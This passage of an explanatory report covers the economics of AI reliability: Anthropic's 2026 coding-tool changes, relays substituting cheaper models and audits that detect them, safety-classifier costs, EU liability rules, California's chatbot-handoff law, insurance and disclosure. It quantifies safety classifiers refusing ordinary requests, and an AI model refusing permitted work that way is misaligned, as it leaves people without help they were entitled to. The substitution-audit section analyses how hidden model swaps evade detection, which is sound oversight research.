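Only the change in reasoning effort was a deliberate trade of some quality for speed. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster, and it announced the change inside the product. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff". The other two changes were also meant to save computing or words, but Anthropic did not expect them to make the tool worse. The caching change probably raised costs instead, because the bug made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored.

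Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models and that customers who used them directly through its API (the connection that lets other companies' software send queries) were unaffected. This fits the account, since the effort setting belonged to the coding tool and not to the model. A user whose code got worse would have had trouble telling whether the tool or the model had changed.

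Testing did not prevent any of this. Human and automated reviews missed the caching bug, and weeks of internal tests found no problem with the instruction to write less. When Anthropic later ran wider tests, one showed a 3 per cent drop. Customers noticed the faults before the company could reproduce them. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

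These customers were unusually well placed to notice, because failing code is easier to spot than a wrong fact in an essay. Yet most users stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to restore high effort, so a provider's choice of default can matter more than the options it offers.

### Is it the model you paid for?

A firm that buys access to a model through another company may get a cheaper model than the one it paid for. *KBF* (2026) explains the incentive for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model, send some of the queries to a cheaper one and keep the difference.

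A customer could not tell from a single answer that a relay was substituting a cheaper model. If the relay sends one query in ten to a substitute that errs 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the overall error rate rises from 5 per cent to 6.5. By the formula given earlier for comparing two error rates, the customer would need to check about 3,800 answers from each source to detect the rise. Auditors instead look for statistical traces of the model itself.

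Substituted models are harder to detect because honest providers run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) found that such instructions could make text-based tests wrongly flag honest providers. Its own test looks at which tools a model uses, and it detected the substitute in all 630 model pairs tested. *KBF* uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of 16 genuine services. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) can also detect quantised versions. It needs only one request per question, which makes the audit cheap and hard for a dishonest provider to recognise.

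Small amounts of cheating remain difficult to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) tried to detect providers that used a substitute model for 10 per cent of requests. It succeeded at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and falsely accused honest providers at most 6.9 per cent of the time. If five providers in 100 cheat, an audit with those rates would catch three or four of them and could also accuse six or seven honest ones, so a customer should repeat the test before cancelling a contract.

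Most of these studies test methods and do not show how common substitution is. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides one of the few counts. It compared 31 commercial services running Llama models with the versions Meta had released. Eleven gave their customers measurably different answers from Meta's versions. That doesn't prove dishonesty, since quantisation or a software fault could also explain the difference.

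Large buyers have the most reason to pay for an audit, as with any test on a sample. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many existing methods require access to the running model's internals or the provider's cooperation, which hosted services seldom offer. Better access would help everyone. Auditing an API would not have revealed Anthropic's problems in 2026, because the API was working normally.

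### What do safety checks add to each query?

Some providers run a second program, a safety classifier, to read what users ask and what the model writes and block dangerous exchanges. Its cost grows with volume, as does the cost of any check on every output. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

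A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that needs much less computing. A very light check, which partly reuses calculations the model has already done, screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This design suits safety checks because almost all traffic is harmless. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 per cent and refusals at 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

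The next table shows what this could mean for a provider with 18 billion queries a week if each query costs 1 cent to run and each needless refusal costs $1 in wasted time and lost business.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per query | 0.237 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Cost of needless refusals per query | 0.38 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Total per query | 0.617 cents | 0.06 cents |
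| Total per year | $5.8 billion | $560 million |

On these assumptions, needless refusals cost more than computing in both years, so a provider that looked only at its computing bill would miss most of the expense. Some legitimate requests are still refused, and OpenAI warns that its real-time checks on biology and cybersecurity can occasionally affect such requests.

Lower costs make it worth guarding against much rarer harms. Suppose blocking an exchange sometimes prevents $10 million of damage. The 2025 system is worth running if this happens at least once in every 1.6 billion queries, and the 2026 system if it happens at least once in every 17 billion.

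The newer system would save the provider in the table more than $5 billion a year, which could justify an enormous research budget. A provider with a thousandth of the traffic would save about $5 million and might do better to wait for someone else's design.

The same check adds a larger percentage to the cost of a query when the model is cheaper. A classifier that costs 0.01 cents adds 1 per cent to the cost of a 1-cent query but 10 per cent to that of a 0.1-cent query. Operators are therefore most tempted to drop it on the cheapest models, which are often the ones that free users get. Checks that reuse the model's own calculations avoid much of this problem because they get cheaper as the model does.

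## Which laws, contracts and insurance terms make firms require more reliability?

A firm that drops a safety check from its cheapest model saves money because other people bear most of the resulting harm. Governments can change that by making the firm pay for more of the harm, by banning machines that err too often, or by giving customers another way to get help. Insurers can also charge a firm more, and business customers can pay it less, when its system is unreliable. Most of these measures are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects.

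### Making firms pay for more of the harm

The European Union's 1985 product liability law did not make clear whether it covered software. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explicitly covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It makes AI developers liable in the same way as manufacturers of physical goods. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

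The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, but a correction moved it by a day, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.) Several of the changes should increase the share of loss that firms bear:

- Victims can claim for property damage of any amount. The old law excluded the first €500, as Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out.
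- A court can order the firm to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the firm refuses.
- If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, showing that a defect is likely can be enough.
- The firm stays liable for faults that its own later updates introduce.
- It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

Suppose a faulty update to a smart thermostat does €300 of damage in each of 10,000 homes, or €3 million in total. Under the old law, the maker would have owed nothing because each loss was below €500. Under the new law, if a quarter of the victims claim, the maker owes €750,000, so a €500,000 test that would have caught the fault would save it money. If only a tenth claim, it owes €300,000, and skipping the test would still be cheaper.

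A firm can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The firm's own knowledge doesn't matter, so it gains nothing by choosing not to look for defects. Countries are allowed to exclude this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It would not help a customer who only loses money, such as someone who missed a return deadline or, like Jake Moffatt, paid full fare because of a chatbot's mistake. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan also leaves its customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. For most of the cheap transactions discussed so far, the directive will therefore not change the share of the loss that the firm bears.

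It is also unclear how the directive applies to bad advice. The directive does not cover information, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not liable under the old law for printing harmful health advice. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives the same advice is defective software or only a source of wrong information.

Claims also expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A claim over a car sold in 2003 with GM's faulty ignition switch would have expired by the time of the 2014 recall.

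The directive will take effect at different times in different countries, because people generally cannot rely on it against a company until their own country has passed a matching law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, and Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in five countries, including Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

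### One claim for many small losses

Collective actions could recover more of customers' small losses. EU countries must let approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, and the new directive keeps that right. In the earlier example based on Moffatt's case, 1,000 customers lost $650 each but only ten claimed, so the company paid about $58,000. If a consumer group won the same $650 for 600 of them, the company would pay $390,000. No single customer would bring a $150,000 lawsuit over $650, but split among 600 customers it would cost $250 each.

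Lawsuits that combine many people's claims work better for machine errors than for human ones. If a program gives everyone the same wrong deadline, one argument covers every claim, and the company's records show who was given that deadline. Different mistakes by 600 employees would have to be argued separately. But somebody still has to discover the error, and lawyers may take much of the money.

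European politicians disagree about whether the EU needs more liability rules for AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. However, that act relies on fines, which do not compensate the person who was harmed.

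In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 to let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Those rules would not cover ordinary errors, such as mistakes in a customer service chat.

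### Setting a minimum standard

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must state that level in the instructions. A person must also be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most customer service chatbots are not high-risk.

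A minimum reliability standard can prevent harm that liability cannot, because it works even if victims don't notice an error or sue, or the firm can't afford to pay them. In the running example, a firm that bears a tenth of its losses could tolerate a machine that errs 94 per cent of the time. A legal maximum error rate of 13 per cent would stop the firm from using it before anyone was hurt.

To choose that maximum, however, a regulator needs to know what the machine saves and what its errors cost. A limit that is too strict can block a machine that would reduce errors. Suppose employees get 8 per cent of units wrong, a machine gets 6 per cent wrong, and the limit for machines is 5 per cent. The firm has to keep its employees, who are under no such limit. At 50 million units a year, they make a million more errors than the machine would. Requiring the machine to do at least as well as the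 people it replaces would avoid this, but it would still exclude some machines whose savings outweigh their extra errors.

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't set a number. This makes it more flexible than aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but also harder to enforce, because a maker could describe almost any accuracy as appropriate until regulators or technical standards define the word.

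Compliance is also largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms most. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $300,000 a year. In the running example, a firm with 500,000 units gains $250,000 a year from a machine that is as accurate as its staff, so it would have to give the machine up. For a firm with 50 million units, which gains $223 million, the compliance cost would be negligible.

### Guaranteeing a way to reach a person

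From 1 January 2027, California will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give customers in the state a simple way to ask for a person when they contact customer service. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes being stuck in an endless loop of automated replies as "chatbot purgatory".

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), requires a company to make a good faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The company must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. Chatbots may not pose as people. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

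The law has broad exceptions. It doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and it exempts hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some regulated telephone and water services. It covers only paid services, so it doesn't help someone who loses a free social media account. A company that has never offered telephone support does not have to start, as long as customers can reach a person some other way.

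An early draft of the California bill allowed only five minutes. The Reason Foundation called this too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), and an industry coalition led by CalChamber (2026) warned that time limits would rush agents and cause mistakes. The appointment option in the final law addresses much of this objection, since a company can move calls from a busy hour to a quiet one instead of hiring more people.

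The cost depends mainly on how many more customers speak to a person. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 customers left the chatbot without an answer; 200 of them called back and 100 gave up. Suppose that under the new law all 300 ask for a person straight away, along with 100 customers whose problems the chatbot would have solved.

| | Before the law | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations at $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
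| Staff conversations at $8, including repeat calls | $3,200 | $4,800 |
| Lost customers at $200 | $4,000 | $0 |
| **Full cost** | **$8,200** | **$5,800** |

The duty adds $1.60 to the cost of an average contact, but the company comes out ahead if it keeps at least eight customers per thousand contacts who would otherwise have left. A company whose customers have nowhere else to go would lose the $1.60. The duty would still be worthwhile for the company and its customers taken together if an answer were worth at least $16 to each of the 100 people per thousand contacts who used to give up.

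With a million contacts a year, such a company would save $1.6 million by ignoring the law. If a court counted each stranded customer as a separate violation, about 160 cases at the maximum penalty would cancel that saving. But only prosecutors could bring those cases, because customers cannot sue under this law. A company can also defend itself by showing that it used commercially reasonable standards designed to comply.

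EU data protection law lets people ask for human review of some important decisions made entirely by machines. Since June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services online have also had the right to reach a person when the seller uses a chatbot. Large platforms in the EU may not rely on automation alone to decide appeals against content removals. Spain comes closest to California with a law passed in December 2025, under which large companies are expected to answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes.

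California's law may already be influencing the companies that sell chatbots. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). They may have other reasons, since many customers want this feature anyway. A better test of the law's effect will be whether Californians get their problems solved more often than other Americans in 2027.

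### Insurance

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charge less for more reliable systems, firms have a reason to improve reliability even before anyone sues them.

In 2026, however, American insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risks. Since January, they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims from outsiders, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the wording was on thousands of policies by September. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that similar exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked for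 them.

Insurers worry about correlated errors. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, $20 million will cover them in all but about two years in a thousand. If the clients all use the same model and all have claims in the same year, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. If keeping money available for claims costs 5 per cent a year, the insurer has to charge each client about $11,000 a year in the first case and $60,000 in the second.

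An insurance exclusion for an automated system's errors makes a wealthy firm more careful, because the firm has to pay for those errors itself. The exclusion has less effect on a firm with too few assets to pay a judgment. Insurance that covers the errors can make a firm less careful. If a firm pays a $60,000 premium whatever its error rate, it has no reason to spend $10,000 on a test that would save its insurer $50,000. The test becomes worthwhile to the firm only if the insurer checks the system and offers a discount.

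Some newer policies require that kind of measurement. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from an initial 95 per cent to 85 per cent, the policy may pay. It would not pay for errors within the expected 5 per cent, so the firm still has a reason to reduce those.

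Many firms don't yet know whether their insurance covers AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A firm that wrongly believes it is insured sees no more reason to be careful than an insured firm does. No public evidence yet shows that either the exclusions or the new policies have made AI systems more reliable.

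### Paying only for solved problems

A company that buys a chatbot can tie the price to its reliability. Intercom charges 99 cents for each query its chatbot resolves, and PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Under these terms, the vendor loses revenue when its chatbot fails, which should encourage it to fix the failures.

This depends on what counts as resolved. In the example of 1,000 customers, the chatbot solved 500 problems, and another 300 customers left without asking for help. If leaving counts as a resolution, the company pays for 800 resolutions at 99 cents each, or $792, which is $1.58 for each problem actually solved. The vendor could earn more by improving the chatbot or by making the button for reaching a person harder to find. California's law limits the second option for the largest companies.

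The company could refuse to pay when the same customer calls back within a week. In this example, that would cut the bill to $594, but the company would still pay for the 100 customers who gave up. Asking a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved would identify some of them.

Neither method catches a wrong answer that the customer believes. Moffatt left satisfied and applied for the refund as the chatbot had advised, which would not have looked like a repeat query. Under such a contract, the vendor would have earned 99 cents from a mistake that cost Moffatt about C$650. Refunding the fee would change little, because it is a tiny fraction of the loss. Payment by outcome therefore works best when customers can tell at once whether they have been helped, as with a password reset.

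### Publishing mistakes

Customers can't favor reliable firms if they can't tell which firms are reliable, so governments could require firms to report their mistakes. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products in the EU have had to report serious security incidents and actively exploited security flaws within 24 hours of learning about them. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). These rules do not cover ordinary wrong answers, so a shop that sent a million customers the wrong return deadline would have to report it only if a security problem caused the error.

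Reporting an error rate would cost a large firm very little. If about 2 per cent of its outputs are wrong, it can estimate the rate to within a quarter of a percentage point by checking about 12,000 of them at random. At $1 a check, that is $12,000, or a fortieth of a cent per unit for a firm with 50 million units. A firm with 50,000 units would pay almost as much, or about 20 cents a unit, so a duty to report makes sense only for firms above a certain size. The regulator would also have to define an error, or each firm could choose a definition that made it look good.

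Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit of whether the tools treat groups differently. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell because the law left employers to decide whether it applied to them.

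Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether public disclosure makes firms safer. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later attributed the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak rather than to the grades. Restaurants may have improved what the inspectors measured without making their food much safer, and an AI company could similarly lower its published error rate without making its system much more reliable.
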